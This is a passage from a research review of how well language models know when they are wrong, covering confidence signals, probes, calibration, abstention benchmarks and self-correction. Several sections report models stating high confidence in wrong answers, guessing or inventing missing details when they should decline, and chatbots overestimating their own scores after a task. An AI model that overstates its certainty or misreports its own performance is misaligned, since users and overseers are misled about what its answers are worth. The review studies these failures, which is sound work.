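These scores still depend on the exact wording. A model that wavers between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" gives each phrase a lower probability without being in any doubt about the city. Kadavath and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2022 paper by showing the model its finished answer, asking whether it was true, and reading the probability of the reply "True". Researchers call the method P(True). In a version with the replies "yes" and "no", the score is

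$$\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no})}.$$

*How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2022 work found models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and could estimate whether their own answers were correct. Models of that time answered without long reasoning, and reasoning changes what the probabilities mean.

### What a chain of thought does to the signals

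A reasoning model's chain of thought has usually settled on an answer before the model writes its final one. The final answer's tokens are then easy to predict from the preceding text, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, studied this in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In one example, a model asked to read off a length answered 3 inches instead of 2, and its confidence in the wrong answer rose sharply as its reasoning converged on it.

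Their main measure, the prediction rejection ratio, measures discrimination rather than calibration. To compute it, one discards answers, starting with the least confident, and tracks the error rate of the rest. A ratio of 1 means the order was perfect, and 0 means it was no better than random. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B answering directly, the same model prompted to use a chain of thought, and a version trained to reason. Agreement is the share of ten samples that match the most common answer.

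| Task | Mode | Accuracy | Token probability | "Yes" probability | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual mathematics | direct | 63.6% | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| | prompted | 70.4% | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| | trained | 80.3% | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Pet breeds | direct | 79.3% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| | prompted | 76.2% | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| | trained | 77.2% | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.22 |

On the mathematics questions, training the model to reason raised its accuracy by 17 points. Token probability became almost useless for finding the remaining errors, while agreement between repeated answers became twice as informative. On two other sets of image questions, token probability also got worse and agreement got better. On pet breeds, however, agreement lost at least half its value for finding errors, although Welch and colleagues describe it as reliable on every dataset. Recognising a breed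 needs little reasoning, and the chain of thought also lowered accuracy there.

The team tested this explanation by masking every mention of the model's eventual answer in chains of thought about everyday images, then recomputing the probability of that answer. The rejection ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 for direct answers, whereas masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. Much of the false confidence therefore came from the answer already appearing in the chain of thought. The test was less conclusive for mathematics, where masking random tokens also damaged the signal, perhaps by breaking up the calculation.

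### Measuring disagreement with semantic entropy

Comparing repeated answers requires a rule for when two of them are the same. Numbers are easy, but "1912" and "It happened in 1912" differ as text and agree in meaning. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues used to detect hallucinations in a 2024 paper in *Nature*, sorts the samples into groups by meaning. A language model judges whether each of two answers implies the other, and if so they go into the same group. In its simplest form, with a share $p_c$ of the samples in group $c$, the entropy is

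$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

Suppose ten samples split into groups of 7, 2 and 1. The groups contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23 to the entropy, for a total of 0.80 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten different answers give the maximum of 2.30 nats. Entropy also depends on how the minority answers are spread, which agreement does not reflect. A split of 7 and 3 gives 0.61 nats and a split of 7, 1, 1 and 1 gives 0.94, although agreement is 70% in both.

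Measuring semantic entropy typically requires five to ten samples per question, so it takes several times as much compute as generating a single answer. It also does not distinguish ten identical right answers from ten identical wrong ones, because the entropy is zero in both cases.

### Errors that repeat in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often models repeat the same error. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model's top-scoring answer and 15 random samples were all wrong and meant the same thing. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and school science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so these made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes. Hägele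 and colleagues found a similar shift towards systematic errors in larger models, though only on easier questions.

The team then tested error detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they built one test set in which every wrong answer varied between samples and another in which every wrong answer repeated. The table gives the range of AUROC scores, where 0.5 is chance.

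| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy fails on repeated errors almost by definition. These errors have an entropy at or near zero, so a right answer can hardly have lower entropy and will often have higher. Probe results are more informative because the definition of a repeated error doesn't force them up or down. Activations evidently carry some information about repeated errors that the answers don't show.

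These models date from 2024. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent but very small test, with two models and 100 trivia questions. One model made nine errors and repeated the same wrong answer in all three extra samples for four of them. The other made eight errors and did this for two.

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. When the questions are sampled repeatedly, 70 of the wrong answers and 600 of the 800 right ones are the same every time. A user who accepts only these unanimous answers keeps 670, of which 70 are wrong. The error rate falls from 20% to about 10%, but the user also discards 200 right answers.

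Different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Tan and colleagues used this difference by passing each answer through a second model and training another probe on that model's activations. Combining the two probes raised the AUROC for detecting repeated errors to between 0.81 and 0.93 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset.

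### Early commitment and lasting uncertainty

When an error becomes detectable may also indicate what kind of error it is. Thoria and colleagues, at Stanford, distinguish committed failures, in which a model settles on a wrong approach early, from persistent uncertainty, in which it remains unsure to the end. They tested pairs of a model and a set of problems, such as Gemma4-31B on programming tasks. From the token probabilities, they calculated measures of doubt, such as the gap between the two most likely tokens, for the first 128 tokens of each response, then for longer openings of up to 2,048 tokens, and finally for the whole text. They used a simple classifier to predict from these measures which responses would fail.

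A pair counted as committed if the prediction was best from an opening and got worse with more text. Presumably the model had chosen its path by then, and later tokens only added noise. A pair counted as persistently uncertain if the prediction kept improving to the end. There were 14 committed pairs and nine persistently uncertain ones. Both classes included small and large models, and the same model could fall into either class depending on the problems.

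The evidence for two distinct processes is weaker than the count suggests. The team reports that an opening beat the full text in all 14 committed pairs, but a pair had to show this advantage to be labeled committed. The average advantage was 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the margin of error included zero for most of the 14 pairs. The classes also describe a model's failures on a whole set of problems, so they don't show which process produced any particular error.

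Thoria and colleagues drew 15 samples per question from three models on graduate-level science questions, including one committed pair. Answer agreement predicted failures much better than token probabilities for all three, scoring about 0.78 against 0.42 on a measure where 1 is perfect. This conflicts with their argument that agreement should fail on committed errors because the model will reach the same wrong answer each time. Evidently, a model can commit early in each run but to different answers in different runs. Adding token probabilities to agreement improved the score by 0.03 to 0.05, a gain too small to be certain with 198 questions.

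*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) supports that reading in one small model with 1.5 billion parameters. It reports that the model's errors in competition mathematics often began early and grew through steps that each followed sensibly from the last. Sometimes another continuation from the same point still reached the right answer. Repeated sampling can expose an early error unless every continuation leads to it.

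### Probing a model's activations

At each layer of its computation, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, known as activations or hidden states. To build a probe, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, save the activations $h$ at a chosen point, and fit a classifier to predict which answers are right. The simplest probe is linear:

$$P(\text{right}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

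Fitting sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ but does not change the language model. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, applied this to six open reasoning models (QwQ-32B and five models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1). They split each chain of thought wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" suggested a new attempt. Another language model then extracted the answer reached in each piece and marked it right or wrong. Most of the probes trained on these marks had an AUROC above 0.7, and the best exceeded 0.9 on AIME competition problems. A linear probe was often enough. A probe on an ordinary chat model of the same family did much worse.

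The activations also carried information about whether an answer would be correct before the model gave it. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe judged 79% of answers correctly at the moment the model gave them, and about 65% when the model had written only a tenth of the text leading up to them. When the researchers stopped the reasoning as soon as a probe's confidence was high enough, the model used up to 24% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. They conclude that reasoning models encode whether their answers are right but don't make full use of this information.

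How well a probe works outside its training data matters more for new problems. The table shows the AUROC of probes for the 8-billion-parameter model, with calibration error (ECE) in brackets.

| Probe trained on | School problems | Harder mathematics | AIME | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School problems (GSM8K) | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
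| Logic puzzles (KnowLogic) | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

When probes were tested on a different kind of problem from the one they were trained on, their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones held up better than the match between their confidence and actual accuracy. The probe trained on logic puzzles ranked AIME answers as well as one trained on AIME itself, but its confidence was off by 31 points on average. Probes trained on mathematics did poorly on logic, where even the probe trained on logic scored only 0.67.

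A probe can also score well without detecting anything about a particular answer. Models get more hard questions wrong, so a probe that only detects difficulty will still rank answers better than chance. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests for this in looped models, which run text through the same layers several times. Early in the reasoning, activations added little to predictions across questions once the baseline included each question's difficulty, so much of the probe's apparent success at that stage came from detecting hard questions. But the activations still distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty can't explain, so the probe also picked up something about the particular attempt.

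Someone repairing a long solution also needs to know where it went wrong. Probes are usually trained on labels that show only whether the final answer was correct. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) obtains more detailed labels by having the model continue many times from each partial solution and recording how often it still reaches the right answer. Generating these continuations takes a lot of computation, but a probe trained on the labels would not need them afterward.

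### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

A probe's success doesn't reveal what it has learnt to read. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, examined this in ten small open-weight models, including Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen models. They used multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, which the models answered directly without a chain of thought. This let the researchers read a model's accuracy on a single question as the probability it gave to the correct option. They also calculated its consistency,

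$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the $M$ options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one.

Accuracy and consistency can differ sharply. If a model gives 97% probability to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy on that question is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

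The team added a linear probe and a small set of extra parameters to each model, and trained both to predict the original model's accuracy on a question before it answered. They held out whole topics for testing, so a model trained on surgery and pharmacology, for example, was tested on ophthalmology. Before training, when asked for their chance of success, the models wrote percentages that had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.73. Some of the gain may come from using a probe instead of a written percentage.

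For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the trained confidence tracked consistency more closely than accuracy, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.81. The probe gave high confidence to many questions on which the model reliably chose a wrong option, and it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing. On arithmetic, the confidence tracked accuracy more closely, with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.84 for consistency.

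Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to distance from the training data. The arithmetic test consisted of easy multiplications, and the training questions included harder multiplications and easy additions. The training questions included nothing as close to the medical and academic test topics. When the researchers tested the arithmetic-trained probes on medical or academic questions, confidence followed consistency there too. Across 38,581 test questions, the less similar a question was to the nearest training questions, the more closely confidence followed consistency instead of accuracy.

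Confidence began to track consistency early in training, and this carried over to every subject. On academic and medical questions, it began to track accuracy only later, and only for the questions used in training. The team compares reading consistency to looking inward, and learning accuracy to watching someone's results and noting which topics they are bad at. Such notes about surgery would be little help in predicting the person's results in philosophy.

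One objection is that a probe at the last layer is next to the output probabilities, from which anyone can calculate consistency. The researchers repeated the study with probes halfway through the models. The overall correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, but confidence still followed consistency. Its advantage in following accuracy on arithmetic nearly disappeared, as did the relationship with distance, which makes that part of the explanation less secure.

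These results suggest why models trained with RLCR gave accurate confidence on familiar subjects and much less accurate confidence elsewhere. They too may have learnt which kinds of question they get right, plus a general sense of how settled an answer is. But Yax and colleagues tested predictions made before an answer and without reasoning, in small models. An RLCR model states its confidence after working through the problem, so that confidence could also reflect flaws in its reasoning.

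Answer agreement can't detect errors that a model makes consistently, and trained confidence is little better on unfamiliar topics, where it mostly tracks agreement. Yax and colleagues suggest that a false belief learnt from the training text may produce the same internal signals as a true one. If so, no reading of those signals would reveal the error.

### Whether models know more than they say

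Tan and colleagues' results are evidence against the strongest form of that suggestion. Their probes achieved an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.79 on repeated errors from a dataset they had not been trained on, which is clearly better than chance, while agreement did not clearly beat chance. The probes had an advantage because they used the model's answer as well as the question. Both datasets also contained short factual questions, so the probes may have learnt to recognise doubtful facts of that kind, and the result may not extend to a proof or a data analysis.

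The visible reasoning contains some of the unused information. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) studied a program that predicts whether an answer is right and was already calibrated for each topic. Among computer-security answers with a predicted confidence of 70–80%, 74.7% were right, so the predictor looked accurate. But when a language model labeled the chains of thought, only 50.0% of the answers in this group whose reasoning had weighed several plausible options were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest. Correcting the predictor for such features lowered its Brier score, a measure of prediction error, by 4.5% to 15.0% on four sets of questions answered by Qwen3-8B.

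Models' activations and reasoning contain evidence of error that their stated confidence and token probabilities leave out. Some of this evidence concerns the particular answer, not just the difficulty of the question. But extracting it took a separate classifier trained on answers that had already been marked. Zhang and colleagues show that a program can use this evidence to stop a model's reasoning sooner, but this doesn't show that the model can use it to find its own mistakes.

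Probes need training answers already marked right or wrong, which is the main obstacle to using them in research on open questions. A laboratory can build a good probe for school mathematics because it has thousands of solved problems, but there are no solved problems close to a new conjecture. Agreement between samples is the signal that carries over best to such work, but it does not reveal a mistake that every sample shares.

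## How well stated confidence matches accuracy, and when models decline to answer

Most users can't train a probe on a language model's activations, and the companies behind the leading reasoning models generally don't release token probabilities. But users can ask a model how sure it is, or tell it that it may decline to answer. Reasoning models tend to state high confidence even when they are wrong. Over the past year some have become much better at declining to answer, but others still guess at most of the questions they can't answer.

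### Asking a model for a number

The simplest way to get a model's stated confidence is to request it along with the answer. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four prompts for this. In the basic prompt, they asked the model for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100. In the second, they told it to analyse the question step by step first. In the third, they had it break the problem into steps and state a confidence for each step and for the final answer. In the fourth, they asked for its five best guesses, with a probability for each, before its final choice.

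The model had to reply in a fixed format, such as "{1950, 80}" for the answer 1950 with 80% confidence. The researchers checked the answers against a key and computed the expected calibration error (ECE). They also reported the maximum calibration error, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any one bin (a group of answers with similar confidence). A bin may contain only a few answers, so one or two unusual answers can determine the maximum.

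Another method is to ask the model for its confidence in a follow-up message. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, asked for a number from 0 to 1. They warn that this number is also generated text, so it may reflect habits from training or the fluency of the preceding reasoning more than the chance that the answer is right. Some replies, such as "moderately confident", also can't be scored by a program. If models hedge like this mainly when they are unsure, discarding those replies makes them look more confident than they are.

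### Four reasoning models on five sets of questions

Mei and colleagues at Princeton University tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and an experimental Gemini 2.0 model, all released between December 2024 and February 2025. Four of their five question sets were multiple choice: ARC-Challenge (school science), parts of MMLU (academic and professional subjects), StrategyQA (questions that need several unstated steps) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The fifth, SimpleQA, contains questions about obscure facts, without answer options.

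All four models stated more than 85% confidence on most questions, often even when they were wrong. They answered over 90% of the ARC and MMLU questions correctly, so calibration looked good there. Calibration was much worse on StrategyQA and GPQA, where accuracy was 10 to 20 points lower, and on SimpleQA, where accuracy was below 40%.

A model that always states the same confidence would produce this pattern. If it always states 90%, its calibration error is 2 points on a test where it gets 92% right and 52 points on one where it gets 38% right. As long as its accuracy stays below its stated confidence, accuracy and calibration error have a correlation of −1 across tests. Mei and colleagues measured a correlation of −1 for Gemini and values close to it for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. For Claude it was −0.69, so Claude's confidence adjusted somewhat to question difficulty. Claude also had the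 lowest calibration error overall, though DeepSeek-R1 did better on StrategyQA and GPQA.

Calibration therefore varied greatly with the type of question, mainly because some types were harder. It was worst on SimpleQA, which tests knowledge retrieval, even though Mei and colleagues describe the models as well calibrated on retrieval and poorly calibrated on questions that need expertise.

The wording of the prompt usually mattered little. Telling a reasoning model to think step by step did not raise its accuracy much or improve its calibration, presumably because it already does so. Asking for five guesses, however, lowered the calibration error of three models, perhaps because they had to consider alternatives, but made Claude less accurate and less well calibrated.

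### Longer reasoning and overconfidence

Two of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, have an adjustable reasoning length. On average, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. The gain was clearest on GPQA, where going from the lowest to the highest setting raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered calibration error by 5.5%. Little changed on StrategyQA. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly, but calibration error rose much more. Reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learnt, such as a painter's date of birth, but a longer chain of thought can make a guess look better supported.

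Mei and colleagues then looked only at questions that a model got wrong at every setting. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the calibration error equals the average confidence. This error rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude from the lowest setting to the highest. They conclude in their abstract that reasoning models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning. That is true of these persistent errors and of SimpleQA, but not of the average over all questions.

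Hiremath and Hiremath attribute the rising confidence to what they call hypothesis lock-in. The model settles on an answer in its first few tokens, and each later token is more likely to support that answer than to contradict it. If stated confidence depends on how consistent the reasoning looks, it will rise as the reasoning gets longer, whether or not the first answer was right. They prove this for an idealised model that never changes its answer, and acknowledge that real models sometimes do. The masking experiment by Welch and colleagues in the previous section found a similar effect in token probabilities.

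One paper's experiment doesn't support its title, which claims that longer reasoning induces overconfidence. The researchers wrote 47 trap questions to provoke common mistakes in counting, syllogisms, spatial reasoning and similar tasks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, answered them under four instructions that ranged from showing no reasoning to trying several approaches and checking the work.

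| Instruction | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence (difference) | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 46% | 95% | 49 points | 0.044 |
| Heavy reasoning | 74% | 98% | 25 points | 0.015 |

With heavy reasoning, confidence rose by about 3 points and accuracy by 28, which halved overconfidence. The argument that reasoning does harm depends on the two intermediate instructions, light and medium. The reported expected calibration error (ECE) rose to 0.104 with light reasoning, and accuracy fell back from 73% with light reasoning to 65% with medium.

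The ECE figures can't be right if they come from the same answers as the other columns. ECE is never smaller than the overall gap between accuracy and average confidence, because it averages absolute gaps, which can't cancel out between bins. An overconfidence of 25 points therefore means an ECE of at least 0.25, not 0.015.

Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge other weaknesses. Only 574 of their 1,368 responses could be scored, leaving about 40 to 50 per setting, so they call their estimates indicative rather than precise. They also tested a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, only without reasoning. Both studies are consistent with the simpler conclusion that longer reasoning reduces errors when a question can be worked out, and that the remaining errors come with the same high confidence or slightly higher.

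### Estimating performance after the task

Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports on a Carnegie Mellon University study that tested whether chatbots can tell when they have done badly on a difficult test, as people usually can. Trent Cash, Danny Oppenheimer and colleagues had people and four chatbots answer trivia questions, predict football results and Academy Award winners, and identify hand-drawn sketches. Each participant estimated their score before and after the task.

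People and chatbots were both overconfident beforehand, but people lowered their estimates afterwards. In Cash's illustration, someone who predicted 18 right answers and got 15 would then typically guess 16. The chatbots did not adjust this way and if anything became more overconfident. On average, Gemini predicted that it would identify 10.03 of 20 sketches, identified 0.93, and then estimated that it had identified 14.40. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5, about as many as the human participants.

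The researchers collected the data over two years, using successive versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. Sonnet was generally less overconfident than the others, but all of these versions are now old. Estimating a total score also differs from rating one answer, because the model must keep track of how a whole series went.

Mei and colleagues tested whether reviewing a single answer helps a model judge it. In a new session, they gave the model the question, the earlier reasoning and the answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. In one example, o3-mini had answered with 75% confidence that an artwork Jasper Johns commissioned from Richard Serra dated from 1961. The correct year was 1969. When asked to find flaws in its reasoning, it wrote that the date rested on rough biographical guesses, and it lowered its stated confidence to 20%.

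The instruction mattered more here than in the first round. Neutrally asking the model to assess the reasoning made average calibration slightly worse, while telling it to identify flaws improved calibration, most of all on SimpleQA. The effect also depended on the model. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini became better calibrated, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its answers given 90% to 95% confidence nearly doubled.

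The critical prompts may have produced these gains by making overconfident models lower their confidence in every answer, including the right ones, rather than by helping them find their errors. On StrategyQA, where the models were usually right, one of the two critical prompts slightly worsened calibration, as we would expect if the models lowered their confidence in every answer. Mei and colleagues report calibration but no measure of discrimination, such as AUROC, which would show whether the models got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

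### Questions that have no answer

A model should sometimes abstain no matter how much it knows, such as when someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a collection of 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions. The collection covers questions with unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, missing context or unclear intent, and questions whose answers depend on personal opinion.

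The Meta team built some of the datasets by editing standard tests. They took questions from GSM8K, GPQA and MMLU that open with background information and removed everything except the final question. The edited versions can't be answered, and the team kept the originals as controls. A response counted as abstention if it expressed ignorance, pointed out what was missing or otherwise avoided a definite answer. A small language model classified the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

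The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions about well-known unknowns to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger models did hardly better than smaller ones. Among the Llama models, average recall was almost the same at 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two open reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were made from, to isolate the effect of reasoning training. Recall was 24% lower on average in the reasoning versions. It fell even on mathematics and science, where accuracy on answerable questions had gone up. The models often invented the missing information and then solved the resulting problem.

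Those two models learnt to reason by imitating other models' written reasoning. Tulu 3 provides more direct evidence about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved during the earlier stages of post-training, except on questions with missing context, and then worsened after the reinforcement learning stage. This fits the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe, since every training question has an answer and the model is never rewarded for pointing out that something is missing.

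With more tokens, the two reasoning models were generally more accurate and declined to answer either less often or as often as before. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results at different settings.

The reasoning models often wrote about their doubts and then gave a definite answer anyway. When the judge saw the chain of thought as well as the final answer, it counted many more responses as uncertain. These included more responses to answerable questions, because the models habitually write "wait" and question themselves even when they are right. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't.

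A prompt that described when to abstain raised abstention recall in both kinds of model without causing many more needless refusals. So instructions seem to affect whether a model declines more than they affect its stated confidence. Kirichenko and colleagues consider such a prompt useful in practice but doubt that it makes models reason better about uncertainty. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and the judge was a small model that misjudged about one response in eight.

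### Questions the model doesn't know the answer to

A question can also have an answer that the model never learnt. In September 2025, alongside the paper by Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI published a comparison of two of its small reasoning models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. A ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

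*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a test whose score reflects this difference. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, so 25 counts as partly correct and 28.0 as wrong. Models get no search tools and are told to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

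If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and declined answers, the main score is

$$\text{index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

A wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right answer adds. The penalty rule of Kalai and colleagues does the same at a confidence threshold of 50%, but they wanted every question to include the threshold. On the same scale, the two OpenAI models would score −51 and −4 on SimpleQA.

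The test also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, not among all questions. In November 2025, GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered 81% of the remaining 61% wrongly, or about 49% of all questions. Its index was therefore 39 minus 49, or about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right, but its hallucination rate was 26%, which gives it an index of about −6. Only three of the 36 models scored above 0, the score a program would get by declining every question. The highest was Claude 4.1 Opus, at 4.8.

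### Scores from November 2025 to autumn 2026

Jackson and colleagues work at Artificial Analysis, which tests other companies' models, so its results do not depend on the developers' own measurements. The company still runs the test and revised it in October 2026. The revised version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, drops questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with earlier ones. The table's shares of wrong answers and most of its hallucination rates are calculated from the published figures, so rounding may shift them by a point or two.

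| Model | Questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | original | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 | 49% |
| GPT-5 | original | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | original | 56% | 40% | 4% | 16 | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | original | 55% | 22% | 23% | 33 | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | original | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 86% |
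| Claude Fable 5.1 | original | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | revised | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | revised | 59% | 5% | 36% | 54 | 11% |

The highest index score on the original questions rose from 5 in November 2025 to 44 in September 2026, when Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Much of that rise came from models answering more questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on Gemini 3 Pro in a different way, answering no more questions correctly but giving just over half as many wrong answers in the results Artificial Analysis published in spring 2026.

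The questions Gemini 3.1 Pro declined were mostly ones Gemini 3 Pro had got wrong, so the newer model had some usable signal of which answers to withhold. Gemini 3 Pro gave a definite answer to about 96% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro to about 77%. If the newer model had withheld a random fifth of the older one's answers, its accuracy would have dropped by about 11 points, but it dropped by one. The results don't show how Google produced this change.

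GPT-5.5, by contrast, had the highest accuracy of any model in April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, but ranked only third on the index because it gave a wrong answer to about 86% of the questions it didn't get right, instead of declining to answer.

The revised test shows the same contrast among the newest models. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, but about one in four of its definite answers is wrong, compared with about one in 14 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable 5.1 would score higher if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half the credit for a right one, and Carbon would score higher if the penalty were larger. If the penalty were three times the credit, as it is at a confidence threshold of 75%, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. However, models might decline more often if the prompt stated the penalty, so this calculation may be unfair to Fable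 5.1.

A model can also get a very low hallucination rate by declining to answer too readily. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but its index is not among the top three. With so few wrong answers, it could miss the top three only if it got fewer than half of the questions right.

Memorisation is unlikely to explain the scores. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private, and the average score across 86 models differed by only 0.2 points between the public and private questions.

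### Calibration and accuracy over time

Calibration has improved with accuracy, partly because a model that always states high confidence becomes better calibrated simply by being right more often. This may be why recent agents in the Princeton reliability tracker were better calibrated but no better at discrimination (giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones) on GAIA.

On hard factual questions, where accuracy is still well below 90%, the improvement varies by model. Gemini 4 Carbon is wrong on about 5% of the revised AA-Omniscience questions and declines most of those it can't answer. Claude Fable 5.1 makes fewer errors overall than Claude 4.1 Opus did on the original questions, but when it can't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer instead of declining 73% of the time, compared with 49% for Claude 4.1 Opus. The comparison is not quite fair, because the questions that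 a more accurate model still can't answer are harder and may include facts it learnt wrongly.

Developers' own figures often don't show how many questions a model declined and how many it answered wrongly. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the report that Anthropic issued with Claude Mythos Preview, says the model got 60.1% right on a set of hard factual questions called 100Q-Hard, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6, and was unsure about 12.9%. If the remaining 27% were wrong answers, Mythos Preview answered wrongly on about two thirds of the questions it didn't get right. It also got 70.2% right on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, but that figure alone doesn't show how many of the other 29.8% it declined.

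## Whether models find and repair their own mistakes

A model that gives a wrong answer with high confidence may still correct it when it reviews it. Researchers call this self-correction without feedback if the model gets no information from a tool, test, person or other model about whether it was right. Reasoning models can recover from many errors while they are still working, but they seldom change an answer once they have reached it. Asking them to reconsider can leave them with fewer right answers overall.

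### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

To correct a wrong solution deliberately, a model has to detect the error, locate the faulty step and repair it. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured these abilities separately on 500 of the more complex problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. To test detection, Li asked each model whether its own wrong solutions were correct. To test location, Li asked the model to name the first faulty step. Nobody had marked the true one, so Li used the model's guess as a hint for another attempt. To test repair, Li asked the model to check its solution and fix any errors, then counted how many of the new answers were right.

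| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Detected | Repaired | Repaired with own hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94% | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66% | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70% | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% |

Claude 3 Haiku repaired more errors than it detected, which is possible because a model can solve a problem again and get it right without identifying the original mistake. Li showed the models only wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100% on detection. Interpreting the detection figures also requires knowing how often the models call correct solutions wrong, which the table doesn't report.

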